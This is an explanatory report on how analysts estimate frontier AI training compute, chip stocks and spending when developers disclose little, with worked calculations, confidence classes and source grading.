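# Measuring compute, capability and investment in frontier AI from incomplete data

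## What is measured and what companies disclose

The companies that build the most capable AI systems, usually called frontier developers, include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They publish little about how much computing power they use, what they spend on it or how capable their models are. Researchers, governments and investors therefore estimate all three from indirect evidence such as chip sales, company accounts, satellite images of data centres, building permits, leaks and scores on public tests.

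### Training and computing power

A large language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In a training run, thousands of chips run the model on text split into small pieces called tokens, compare its prediction of each next token with the actual one, and adjust the parameters to reduce the error. Developers then train the model further, in a stage called post-training, to follow instructions, reason at length or use tools. The model's training compute is the total amount of arithmetic done in both stages.

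Compute matters because a model's error falls in a regular way as compute increases. OpenAI's *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, reports that error followed a power law in compute across eight models of between 125 million and 175 billion parameters. The company's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes using the same regularity to forecast GPT-4's final error. OpenAI fitted the curve L(C) = aC^b + c to smaller models, where L is the error, C is the compute and c is the error that no amount of compute removes. The curve predicted GPT-4's final error accurately, although the smaller models had used at most a ten-thousandth of its compute.

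Prediction error is not a direct measure of usefulness, and the link between compute and performance is looser for finished models. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) finds that the best performance attainable after post-training rises steadily with compute, while models that have not been post-trained often break this pattern from one model family to the next. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) covers 809 models from 2022 to 2025 and attributes 80–90% of performance differences at the frontier to training compute. It also finds that, after allowing for developer and release date, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much out of their compute as models at the 10th. Estimates of a model's capability based only on its compute can therefore be badly wrong, so capability needs to be measured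 separately.

### Five quantities that are easy to confuse

A model's training compute is the total computation used to train it, which is fixed once training ends. Chip counts measure computing capacity, and there are several different sets of chips to count.

Chip sales are the broadest measure of AI compute. *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, from the nonprofit research organisation Epoch AI, put the world total at the equivalent of more than 15 million Nvidia H100 chips by January 2026. Epoch AI tries to count chips once their makers have delivered them, but a delivered chip may wait months for a building and a power connection, so the total may include chips that are not yet in use.

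Epoch AI estimates that Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle (the "hyperscalers", the largest cloud and internet companies) own about two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity, up from about 60% at the start of 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, rent nearly all the computing capacity they use from such companies, so a count of chips by owner would barely include them.

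Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* counts the chips used by OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. The count includes chips used for research and for serving customers as well as for training, so a developer's total is by itself a poor guide to the size of its next training run.

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The quarterly figure gives an annual run rate (the quarter's spending multiplied by four) of close to $40 billion. Building a one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion in upfront capital expenditure (capex). When an AI developer rents such a data centre, the owner records capex and the developer records rent for the same chips, so adding the two counts the chips twice.

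### Units

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Training most language models takes roughly 6 × parameters × tokens FLOP, because each token requires two operations per parameter to process and four more per parameter to work out how to adjust the parameters. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which gives an estimate of 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists 3.14 × 10²³.

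FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures a chip's speed. An H100 can perform at most 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, but chips in a training run spend much of their time waiting for data. Epoch AI estimates that they typically achieve 30–50% of peak speed, a share that engineers call utilisation. At 40% utilisation, a thousand H100s would complete GPT-3's training computation in about four and a half days, if the whole run could use 8-bit numbers.

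The H100-equivalent (H100e) puts different chips on one scale by dividing each chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts a million of them as 2.3 million H100e. The conversion does not account for memory or software. Epoch AI cautions that it works better for training, where arithmetic is usually the bottleneck, than for serving users.

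IT power is the peak electrical power that a data centre's computing equipment draws. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of the whole facility's power to its IT power, and the difference between the two is mostly cooling. For example, 100,000 H100 chips at 700 watts each draw 70 megawatts. Including the servers around them multiplies this by 1.82, for an IT power of about 127 megawatts. At a PUE of 1.08, Epoch AI's value for 2025, the whole site draws about 138 megawatts. If a news story gives a site's "power" without a definition, readers could misinterpret the figure by nearly a factor of two.

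### Orders of magnitude, intervals and Monte Carlo estimates

Quantities in this field differ so much that people compare them in orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Half an order of magnitude is a factor of about three.

A 90% interval is a range with a 90% chance of containing the true value. Epoch AI gives each training compute estimate in its database one of three such intervals, which extend a factor of 3 either way for estimates labeled "Confident", 10 for "Likely" and 31 for "Speculative". A speculative estimate of 10²⁵ FLOP has an interval that runs from GPT-3's training compute to about a thousand times as much. Estimates of chip sales are much more precise, with most intervals extending only about a factor of 1.5 either way.

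Most estimates multiply several uncertain inputs, and the uncertainty of the product depends partly on whether those inputs vary independently. Suppose an analyst believes that a run used 20,000 to 30,000 chips for 80 to 100 days at 30–50% utilisation, and that each range is a 90% interval. Multiplying the low ends gives 480,000 chip-days at full speed, and multiplying the high ends gives 1.5 million, but the inputs will rarely all be low or all be high at once. A Monte Carlo estimate draws a random value for each input, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 90% of the results here is narrower, from about 600,000 to 1.2 million, provided the inputs vary independently. If the analyst took both the chip count and the duration from one leaked memo, and both were overstated in the memo, the errors are in the same direction and the computed range is too narrow.

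### How disclosure shrank

In 2020 an outsider had little need to estimate a leading model's training compute. OpenAI's GPT-3 paper gave the number of layers, batch size and learning rate for all eight models, and an appendix listed the compute used to train them. The paper also gave the number of training tokens, the weight of each of the five text collections in the training mix, and the type of chip, Nvidia's V100, in a cluster provided by Microsoft. As late as 2022, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* could tabulate parameters, tokens and training FLOP for rival models from Google and DeepMind. The largest, Google's PaLM, took 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about eight times GPT-3's total.

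The GPT-4 report of March 2023 broke with this practice. OpenAI withheld the model's size and architecture, the hardware, the training compute, the construction of the dataset and the training method, citing competition and the safety implications of large models. The charts showing how well the company had predicted GPT-4's performance give compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's, so readers can see that the forecast worked but not how much compute the training run used.

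The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic project, has scored AI companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of disclosure since 2023. The newest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies. Their average was 40.69 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 but above the 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

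The average score on the nine compute indicators was 26%. OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Midjourney scored zero. Google, Amazon, Alibaba and xAI earned one point each for naming their compute providers. Only IBM and the business software company Writer disclosed how much compute their final training run used, and their projects are small by frontier standards. IBM put the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million. Wan and colleagues note that developers reveal the least about compute for the models that probably used the most. They suspect that companies now regard compute as a competitive advantage. IBM's perfect score on compute shows that disclosure is feasible, though IBM also had less sensitive information to disclose.

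The decline can't be measured as precisely as the drop from 58 to 41 suggests, because the researchers replaced 55 of the 100 indicators, left only nine unchanged and made several stricter. Cases in which a company stopped disclosing something are firmer evidence. For example, the Israeli developer AI21 Labs reported 6.00 × 10²³ FLOP for its model in 2024 but gave no figure in 2025. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) also found that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% a year earlier. Estimators' own databases now have gaps too. Costa's *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) found no compute estimate for any of the closed 2026 models in its sample. New transparency laws may reverse part of this decline in disclosure.

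### Grading the sources

The remaining evidence is a mix of documents by people with different knowledge and motives. When grading a document, it helps to ask what its author could know and what the author would gain if readers believed a high figure or a low one.

| Source | What its author can know | What a high or low figure gains | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audited filing | Total revenue, costs and assets; seldom which chip or model they belong to | Managers prefer high revenue and low costs, but false figures carry legal penalties | Strong on money, weak on chips |
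| Permit | The generators, cooling and floor space a builder intends for one site | A high figure leaves room to expand; a low one may avoid stricter rules | Strong on what may go up, weak on when it will run |
| Company statement | Anything about the company itself | High capacity impresses investors and customers; a low training cost suggests skill | Good if precise and dated, poor if it describes plans |
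| Analyst estimate | Orders, prices and talk among suppliers | Striking detail sells subscriptions, and clients may hold the shares | Middling; better with a published method |
| Leak | Perhaps one number, exactly | Usually unknown | Weak until a second, independent source agrees |
| Rival's claim | The rival's own costs, and gossip from shared suppliers | The rival gains if a competitor looks wasteful or behind | Weakest; a lead to check |

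A figure's grade depends on the question it is used to answer. Nvidia reported $115.3 billion of data-centre revenue for its 2025 fiscal year, $102.3 billion of it from computing products, and few numbers in the field are more reliable. But Epoch AI points out that Nvidia does not consistently break its sales down by chip, so anyone who wants the number of H100s must get prices and a product mix from elsewhere. The evidence is thinner still for Amazon's Trainium chips. Large Trainium data centres give a minimum for the number of chips, but few analysts cover the chip, and Epoch AI has less confidence in its Trainium estimate than in its estimates for the other big chip designers.

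GPT-4 illustrates the limits of leaked information. The commercial research firm SemiAnalysis published what it presented as the model's parameter count, token count and training cost, which OpenAI had withheld. OpenAI's engineers could have known these figures exactly, but outside readers cannot tell which were passed on accurately. Epoch AI, whose GPT-4 figure also depends on secondhand reporting, classifies that figure as "Speculative".

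A figure that goes against its author's interest deserves extra weight in any type of source. Several articles that repeat the same leak count as one source.

### Who does the tracking

Epoch AI produces many of the public figures on compute, including those on chip sales, training runs and data centres. By September 2026, its *AI data centers* project was using satellite images and permits to track 86 sites, with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing capacity. Epoch AI's money comes mainly from donors. Its *Our Funding* page lists $22.7 million from the grant-maker Coefficient Giving in October 2026, and about $48 million from it since 2022. Epoch AI has also worked with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, whose models it measures, and it invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI shares.

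These ties have caused trouble once, over FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of hard mathematics problems. OpenAI funded the benchmark and was the only AI company with access to it. Epoch AI's *What is Epoch* concedes that this access reduced confidence in OpenAI's results, and that the organisation made a mistake in how it disclosed the funding.

METR, a nonprofit funded mainly by donations, measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, are taxpayer-funded and evaluate models for their governments. Firms such as SemiAnalysis sell their research, partly to investors. These groups are not fully independent of one another. Epoch AI worked for METR on a software engineering benchmark in 2025, and it relies on commercial analysts when assigning chips to owners, so matching figures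 from two trackers may come from a single estimate.

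## Estimating the compute used to train one model

Researchers estimate a model's training compute in three ways. They count the operations using the model's size and the amount of text it trained on, they calculate how much arithmetic the developer's chips could have done, or they infer the compute from the model's test scores. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its database of AI models, recommends counting operations whenever a developer has published enough detail, because calculations from hardware usually involve guessing what share of the chips' capacity was used. Researchers fall back on test scores when a developer has published almost nothing.

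### Counting operations

A language model consists mostly of layers that multiply their inputs by a table of parameters. Most language models still follow the design of the original transformer, a 2017 Google model. One of its layers takes in 1,024 numbers and puts out 4,096, so it has about 4.2 million parameters. For each token, the chip multiplies every parameter by an input and adds the result to a running total. That makes two operations per parameter, or 8.4 million for the layer.

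Training also requires a backward pass, in which the chip works out how to reduce the error. At each layer it calculates how the error depends on the parameters, in order to adjust them, and how the error depends on the layer's inputs, in order to continue the calculation in the layer before. Each calculation takes another multiplication and addition per parameter, so the backward pass costs four operations per parameter. Together the two passes account for the six in the formula for training compute:

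C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, with a token counted again each time the developer reuses it.

The formula is approximate. For the original transformer, it gives 9.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, while Epoch AI's layer-by-layer count comes to 7.0 × 10¹⁸. It overestimates because about 30% of the model's parameters are in tables that convert words into numbers, and the chip looks these parameters up instead of multiplying by them. Such tables are a much smaller share of large models. The formula can underestimate compute for long texts because attention, the step in which a model compares tokens with one another, takes extra operations that depend on the length of the text and not on N. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of Chinese models, describes attention as the dominant bottleneck at extreme lengths.

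Many recent models are mixtures of experts. Their parameters are divided into many blocks, called experts, and the model uses only a few of them for each token. For these models, N should be the number of active parameters, which are those used for any one token. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but activates only 49 billion per token. DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens, so pre-training (the stage spent on predicting text) took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using the total number of parameters would give an estimate 33 times too high.

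### Chips, time and utilisation

The hardware method multiplies four quantities:

C = chips × time × peak speed per chip × utilisation

Epoch AI's worked example is ImageGPT, an image model that OpenAI released in 2020. OpenAI wrote that the largest version took roughly 2,500 V100-days, which is the number of V100 chips multiplied by the number of days. The company did not give the number format. Epoch AI assumed 16-bit numbers, as it expected of a large company in 2020, and the V100's peak speed for these is 125 trillion FLOP/s. With an assumed utilisation of 30%, and 86,400 seconds in a day, the calculation is:

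2,500 × (125 × 10¹²) × 0.3 × 86,400 = 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

At 50% utilisation the result would be 1.35 × 10²², so the guess about utilisation changes the answer by less than a factor of two.

A missing duration is harder to deal with. In an analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI assumed that one training run lasted between 90 and 165 days. It has also estimated that after about nine months, with an interval of 6 to 14 months, a run is too long to be economical, because the developer would do better to start later with faster chips and better algorithms.

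Some estimates start from the training budget. Dividing it by the hourly rental price of a chip gives chip-hours, and the rest of the calculation is the same. Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable AI models*, which republishes Epoch AI's figures, labels cost-based estimates separately. Cost-based estimates tend to be imprecise. Anthropic indicated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train, and Epoch AI derived a range of 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP from that.

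### Checking one method against the other

When a developer publishes active parameters, tokens and chip-hours, an analyst can use both methods on the same model and solve for utilisation. An implausible result means that one of the inputs is wrong or the analyst has misunderstood it.

DeepSeek-V3 is a good test case because its developer published all three. It is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its parameters. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), it has 37 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek pre-trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens in 2.664 million chip-hours. The chips were H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with the same speed in 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic but slower links between chips. The calculation has three steps:

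- Operations: 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Chip time: 2.664 million hours × 3,600 = 9.6 × 10⁹ chip-seconds.
- Speed achieved: dividing the first by the second gives about 343 trillion FLOP/s per chip.

DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in 8-bit numbers, for which the chip's peak speed is 1,979 trillion FLOP/s. Utilisation was therefore about 17%, well below the usual 30–50%. It was 35% when measured against the 16-bit peak, which is half as high. An analyst who knew only the chip-hours and assumed 40% utilisation of the 8-bit peak would have estimated 7.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than twice the counted figure.

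Low utilisation is plausible for this kind of model because a mixture of experts has to move data between chips that hold different experts, which often leaves the chips idle. *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports that average utilisation fell from 35.7% for models with a single expert to 22.0% for models with 32. These models were very small, but the comparison suggests that 30–50% is too high a default for mixtures of experts.

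The same check works for two dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists the figures for Apertus-70B, a Swiss public-sector model, and Olmo 3.1, from the Allen Institute for AI. The models were trained on H200 and H100 chips, which have the same 16-bit peak as the H800.

| Model | Active parameters | Tokens | Counted FLOP | Chip-hours | Share of 16-bit peak |
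|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.66 million | 35% |
| Apertus-70B | 70 billion | about 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | about 6 million | 29% |
| Olmo 3.1 | 32 billion | 6.1 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | about 1.38 million | 24% |

All three results are believable, though the chip-hours for Apertus and Olmo may include work other than pre-training, which would make utilisation look lower than it was.

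*Buy versus Build an LLM* lists about 5 billion active parameters and 2.1 million H100-hours for OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss, but no token count. If the chips ran at 30–50% of their 16-bit peak, those hours amount to 2.2–3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using that much compute on pre-training alone would have taken 75 to 125 trillion tokens, two to four times as many as DeepSeek-V4-Pro used. Either the chips ran far below normal utilisation or OpenAI spent many of the hours on post-training.

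The check is unlikely to catch moderate errors. If DeepSeek had published half as many chip-hours for V3, the implied 8-bit utilisation would have been 35%, which would not have looked suspicious. Only a figure below about a sixth of the published one would have been physically impossible. The inputs also come from one document, and DeepSeek had a reason to prefer a low number because it presents economical training as one of the model's main achievements.

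### Inferring compute from test scores

Developers of closed models often don't publish token counts or chip-hours, but they do publish benchmark scores. Models trained with more compute tend to score higher, so an analyst can estimate a model's training compute from its scores.

Epoch AI begins with models whose compute it already knows, and plots their scores on a benchmark such as MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) against the logarithm of their compute. It then fits a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that is flat at very low and very high scores and steep in between. In its simplest form the curve is:

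s = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − x₀)))

Here s is the score as a fraction of the maximum, x is the logarithm of the compute, x₀ is the point at which models score one half, and k sets the steepness. Solving for x gives the inverse:

x = x₀ + (1/k) × ln(s / (1 − s))

To estimate a model's unknown training compute, the analyst finds its benchmark score on a fitted curve of score against compute and reads off the corresponding training compute. Epoch AI repeats this for every benchmark on which the model has a score and takes the median of the estimates. Because algorithms improve over time, Epoch AI fits the curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family.

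The inverse is unreliable near the top of the curve, because a rise in score from 95% to 97% moves the estimate of x almost seven times as far as a rise from 50% to 52%. Scores on a benchmark that most new models nearly solve are therefore weak evidence of their compute.

To test the method, Epoch AI left out one model of known compute at a time, refitted the curves and compared the estimate with the true value. The average error was a factor of 2.2, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0. The estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times too high, and the estimate for the largest Llama 3 model was about a third too low.

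These errors probably understate the uncertainty for closed models. Cross-validation is possible only for models with known compute, and Epoch AI's listed examples are all open-weight models. If leading companies have better training methods than open-weight developers, their models reach the same scores with less compute, and the curves overestimate how much they used. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* found that differences in efficiency between developers can be large. Epoch AI does not use the method for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which work through a problem at length before answering and so score higher for a given amount of training compute.

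Compute estimates derived from a model's score are unsuitable for studying how compute affects capability, because the analyst has already assumed a curve relating the two. On a plot of scores against compute, the model will lie on or close to that curve. Including such points makes the relationship look tighter than it is and hides any model that was unusually efficient. Epoch AI's database records the estimation method for each model so that users can filter these entries out.

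### Confidence classes

Epoch AI assigns its confidence classes, with their factors of 3, 10 and 31, according to how much it had to assume. An estimate is "Confident" if the developer reported the details or if the only real assumption is a utilisation of 30–50%. "Likely" estimates rest on larger assumptions. For example, the MedBERT paper reports that the medical language model was trained for a week on one V100, but not which number format was used or whether the training used the chip's faster matrix circuits. These missing details could change the estimate by a factor of 4. "Speculative" estimates depend almost entirely on plausible ranges for unreported quantities.

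Epoch AI's "Speculative" estimate for GPT-4, which relies on secondhand reports of the training time and hardware, is 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A factor of 31 either way gives an interval from 6.8 × 10²³ to 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The lower end is only about twice GPT-3's compute and well below that of Google's PaLM, which came out a year before GPT-4. Few analysts would take such a low value seriously, so the interval is best read as the uncertainty of "Speculative" estimates in general rather than a judgement about GPT-4 in particular.

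A model's label reflects the least certain of its compute, parameter count and dataset size, so a model with a good compute estimate can have a poor label. Epoch AI also labels GPT-4 inconsistently. Its list of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP uses the labels "High-precision", "Low-precision" and "Speculative", and GPT-4 is listed as "Low-precision". When a decision depends on one model, it is better to build an interval from the evidence about that model. Epoch AI did this for GPT-4o in its analysis of OpenAI's spending, using a range of 1 × 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with a 10% chance that the true value was below the range and a 10% chance that it was above.

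### Where estimates go wrong

Errors in the hardware method often come from using the wrong peak speed. Chips calculate faster with shorter, less precise numbers, and an H100 is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. Nvidia's data sheets often list a speed that is double again, which a chip reaches only with structured sparsity, where half the parameters in each small group are zero. Ordinary training runs don't have this property. (Mixture-of-experts models are also called sparse, but in an unrelated sense.) For the H100's 8-bit arithmetic, the speed with sparsity is 3,958 trillion FLOP/s. Applying it to a 16-bit run would overestimate the compute by a factor of four.

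Epoch AI counts an operation as one FLOP whether its number format is 8-bit or 16-bit, although an 8-bit operation takes half the chip time. Two models with equal training compute can therefore have used different amounts of chip time.

Adding up training compute across models can count the same base model several times, because developers often start from a finished model and train it further. Llama-SEA-LION-v3-70B-IT, for example, adapts a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to Southeast Asian languages with another 200 billion tokens. By the formula, training on those tokens took 8.4 × 10²² FLOP, just over 1% of the 6.3 × 10²⁴ that Epoch AI gives for the Llama 3 model of that size. Epoch AI includes the base model's compute in an entry's training compute and records later fine-tuning in a separate column.

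Reinforcement learning has become a more serious problem for the counting method. In this form of post-training, a model writes many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and the developer trains the model to favour the attempts that scored well. Writing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, and training on it takes another six. The total depends on how many tokens the model wrote, which developers rarely publish. Reinforcement learning also makes the hardware method less accurate, because writing text one token at a time typically leaves chips less busy than training does.

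Leaving out post-training made little difference to compute estimates for older models. Post-training took 5,000 of DeepSeek-V3's 2.788 million chip-hours, or 0.2%. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) says that most language models once used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training, but that developers began to expand post-training rapidly after September 2024. It roughly estimates that the new techniques let a developer reach the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training. OpenAI had previously used about 100 times more training compute with each whole-numbered generation, but Epoch AI concludes that GPT-5 probably took less than GPT-4.5, which nobody could have inferred from its name or scores.

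The compute used to train DeepSeek-V4 would be difficult to count in full even with good disclosure. DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics and coding, each with its own reinforcement learning, and then trained a single model to imitate them. The 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP for V4-Pro's pre-training is therefore a minimum for its total training compute.

In distillation, a student model is trained to imitate a teacher model, and it is unclear whether the teacher's compute belongs in the student's total. DeepSeek-V3 learned some of its reasoning from a model in the company's R1 series, but the 2.788 million chip-hours cover only V3's own official training. Including all of the teacher's compute would count the same computation again for every student, while leaving it out gives a total too low to have produced the student without the teacher.

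Synthetic data, which is text that other models write for training, creates a similar difficulty. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes an American open-weight model with 13 billion active parameters and 17 trillion training tokens, or about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The company DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens for its training data. If the models that wrote them had 100 billion active parameters, a size chosen here for illustration, generating the tokens would have taken 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than the pre-training. With models a tenth of that size, it would have added about 12% to the pre-training compute.

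An estimate should therefore state which of these items it includes. A copy of Epoch AI's database on DataHub has separate fields for compute used on the base model, on post-training, and on distillation or synthetic data, so users can apply their own definition. Laws with compute thresholds need their own counting rules. These totals normally exclude experiments before the final run.

### The largest known runs

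xAI's Grok 4 has the largest training run with a public estimate, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to a summary of Epoch AI's findings from September 2026. That is roughly 24 times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. The following figures for earlier models come from Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of runs above 10²⁵ FLOP.

| Model | Estimated FLOP | Main evidence | Epoch AI's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 (xAI) | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | Training time, hardware, statements by xAI and Elon Musk | High-precision |
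| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | Comparison with other models | Speculative |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | Benchmark scores | Low-precision |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra (Google) | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | Benchmark scores and hardware | Low-precision |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Parameters and tokens | High-precision |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Hardware and duration, secondhand | Low-precision |

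The figure for Llama 3.1 405B is the firmest because Meta published both inputs to the formula. The Grok-3 figure relies partly on statements by a company and an owner who benefit if the model seems large, so the label "High-precision" seems generous. Epoch AI based its Claude Opus 4 estimate on its estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an earlier and smaller model, and reasoned that training Opus 4 probably took between 5 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

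The listed training compute for GPT-4.5 is probably too low. In its article on GPT-5, Epoch AI estimated that Grok 4 cost about $500 million to train, and used $200 million as an illustrative figure for GPT-4.5's pre-training. Grok 4's training compute was about 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar. At that rate, $200 million would buy 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, three times the listed value. GPT-4.5 may have cost more per operation, but a gap of this size is also normal for an estimate based on benchmark scores.

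Other models on the list, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, have no numerical estimate. Epoch AI judges only that training them probably took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and it names another 22 models that might have exceeded that threshold.

The largest known training run may now be much smaller than the largest actual one. The September summary lists the biggest known data centre at about 700,000 H100e, but Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, lists SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 at 1.5 million, so the summary was at least partly out of date. The hardware formula gives a rough ceiling for a run at that site. If all of Colossus 2 trained one model for 90 days at 40% of its 8-bit peak, it would complete about 9 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or 18 times the estimate for Grok 4. SpaceXAI is unlikely to devote the whole site to one run, but it could easily do a run several times larger than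 Grok 4's.

In November 2026, OpenAI published a new kind of evidence, the prediction error of its models after pre-training. An analyst could in principle put these errors into a curve like the one OpenAI fitted for GPT-4 and solve for compute. However, such a curve holds only for one training method, and better methods reach the same error with less compute. The blogger thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 have similar errors, but the two models may still have used different amounts of compute. The errors also differ little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, because most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from post-training.

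## Counting AI chips from sales figures and assigning them to owners

Estimates of training compute cover one model at a time and leave out the chips that developers use for experiments and for serving customers. A top-down estimate starts from chipmakers' revenue and covers nearly all the world's AI chips. Analysts divide revenue by average price to get the number of chips, then use each chip's specifications to convert that number to H100 equivalents (H100e). They then use evidence about the buyers to divide the total among owners.

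### From revenue to computing capacity

Epoch AI's quarterly sales table values Nvidia's sales of H100s and H200s in the third quarter of 2024 at $19.8 billion. At an average price of $25,000, that is 791,332 chips. Each counts as one H100e, because the H100 and H200 have the same peak speed. The table also includes $3.3 billion of H20s, a slower chip that Nvidia made for China to comply with US export rules. At $12,000 each, that is 274,454 chips, but an H20 has only 15% of an H100's peak speed, so the H20s add 41,050 H100e.

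The 90% interval for the number of H100s and H200s runs from 676,000 to 930,000. An error in the assumed price produces an error of similar size in the chip count. If buyers paid $27,500 on average, the same revenue would mean 9% fewer chips. The split of revenue between chip types also matters, because a dollar spent on H20s buys less than a third as much computing capacity as a dollar spent on H100s. Epoch AI checks its results against the shipment totals Nvidia occasionally gives for its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, H200 and H20, and for the newer Blackwell generation.

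### The world total and its growth

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) attributes about 5 million H100e to Google, roughly 25% of the world total. This implies a total of about 20 million at the end of 2025.

Growth rates give a rougher estimate for mid-2026. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled during 2025, which implies about 11.5 million H100e in mid-2025 if growth was steady. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that the stock then grew 2.6-fold in the year to the second quarter of 2026. Together, these figures imply that chipmakers had sold about 30 million H100e by then.

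The computing capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024, according to the latest estimate, *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026). Epoch AI puts the 2023 rate at roughly sixfold and sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but these are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had recorded no revenue from its new Rubin chips by the end of July.

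The number of chips grows more slowly than their capacity. Broadcom helps Google design its TPUs and supplies them to it. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom shipped about 65% more TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, while their combined capacity doubled to 2 million H100e. News reports often don't make clear whether a figure measures number or capacity. For example, *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, by Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, cites Epoch AI for a total of about 20 million "AI chips", which could mean physical chips or H100e.

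### Dividing Nvidia's sales among the hyperscalers

Nvidia does not name its largest customers in its filings, and many of the direct customers it lists build the chips into servers and sell them on. Epoch AI's *Methodology* therefore starts from Nvidia's statements about groups of final customers. For the quarters ending in January, April and July 2025, Nvidia attributed about 50% of its data-centre revenue to "large cloud service providers", which Epoch AI takes to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. For the quarter ending in January 2026, it attributed slightly over 50% to "hyperscalers", a group that also includes Meta. Including Meta would have raised the earlier figure to about 60%, so the hyperscalers' share had fallen.

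Analysts' estimates help divide this revenue among the companies. Bloomberg's analysts estimated each company's share of Nvidia's total revenue. The research firm Omdia estimated how many chips each bought in 2024: 485,000 for Microsoft, 224,000 for Meta, 196,000 for Amazon, 169,000 for Google and 125,000 for Oracle. To compare the two sets of estimates, Epoch AI scaled Omdia's counts to add up to 45% of Nvidia's revenue, which is Bloomberg's total for four companies plus an allowance for Oracle. The scaled figures can therefore confirm how purchases were split among the five companies, but not the companies' combined share of Nvidia's revenue.

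Nvidia also sells gaming chips and other products that hyperscalers are assumed not to buy. Data-centre products made up about 88% of its revenue in 2024, so dividing a customer's share of total revenue by 0.88 gives its share of data-centre revenue. For example, Meta's 9.5% share of total revenue becomes about 11% of data-centre revenue.

| Estimate | Microsoft | Meta | Amazon | Google | Oracle | What determined the figures |
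|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg, share of total revenue | 19% | 9.3% | 7.5% | 5.6% | – | Analysts' judgement |
| Omdia, scaled to 45% | 18% | 8.4% | 7.4% | 6.3% | 4.7% | Chip counts for the proportions, Bloomberg for the total |
| Rounded average | 19% | 9.5% | 7% | 7% | – | Both analysts |
| Share of data-centre revenue, 2024 | 21% | 11% | 8% | 8% | about 5% | The 88% conversion; Omdia for Oracle |
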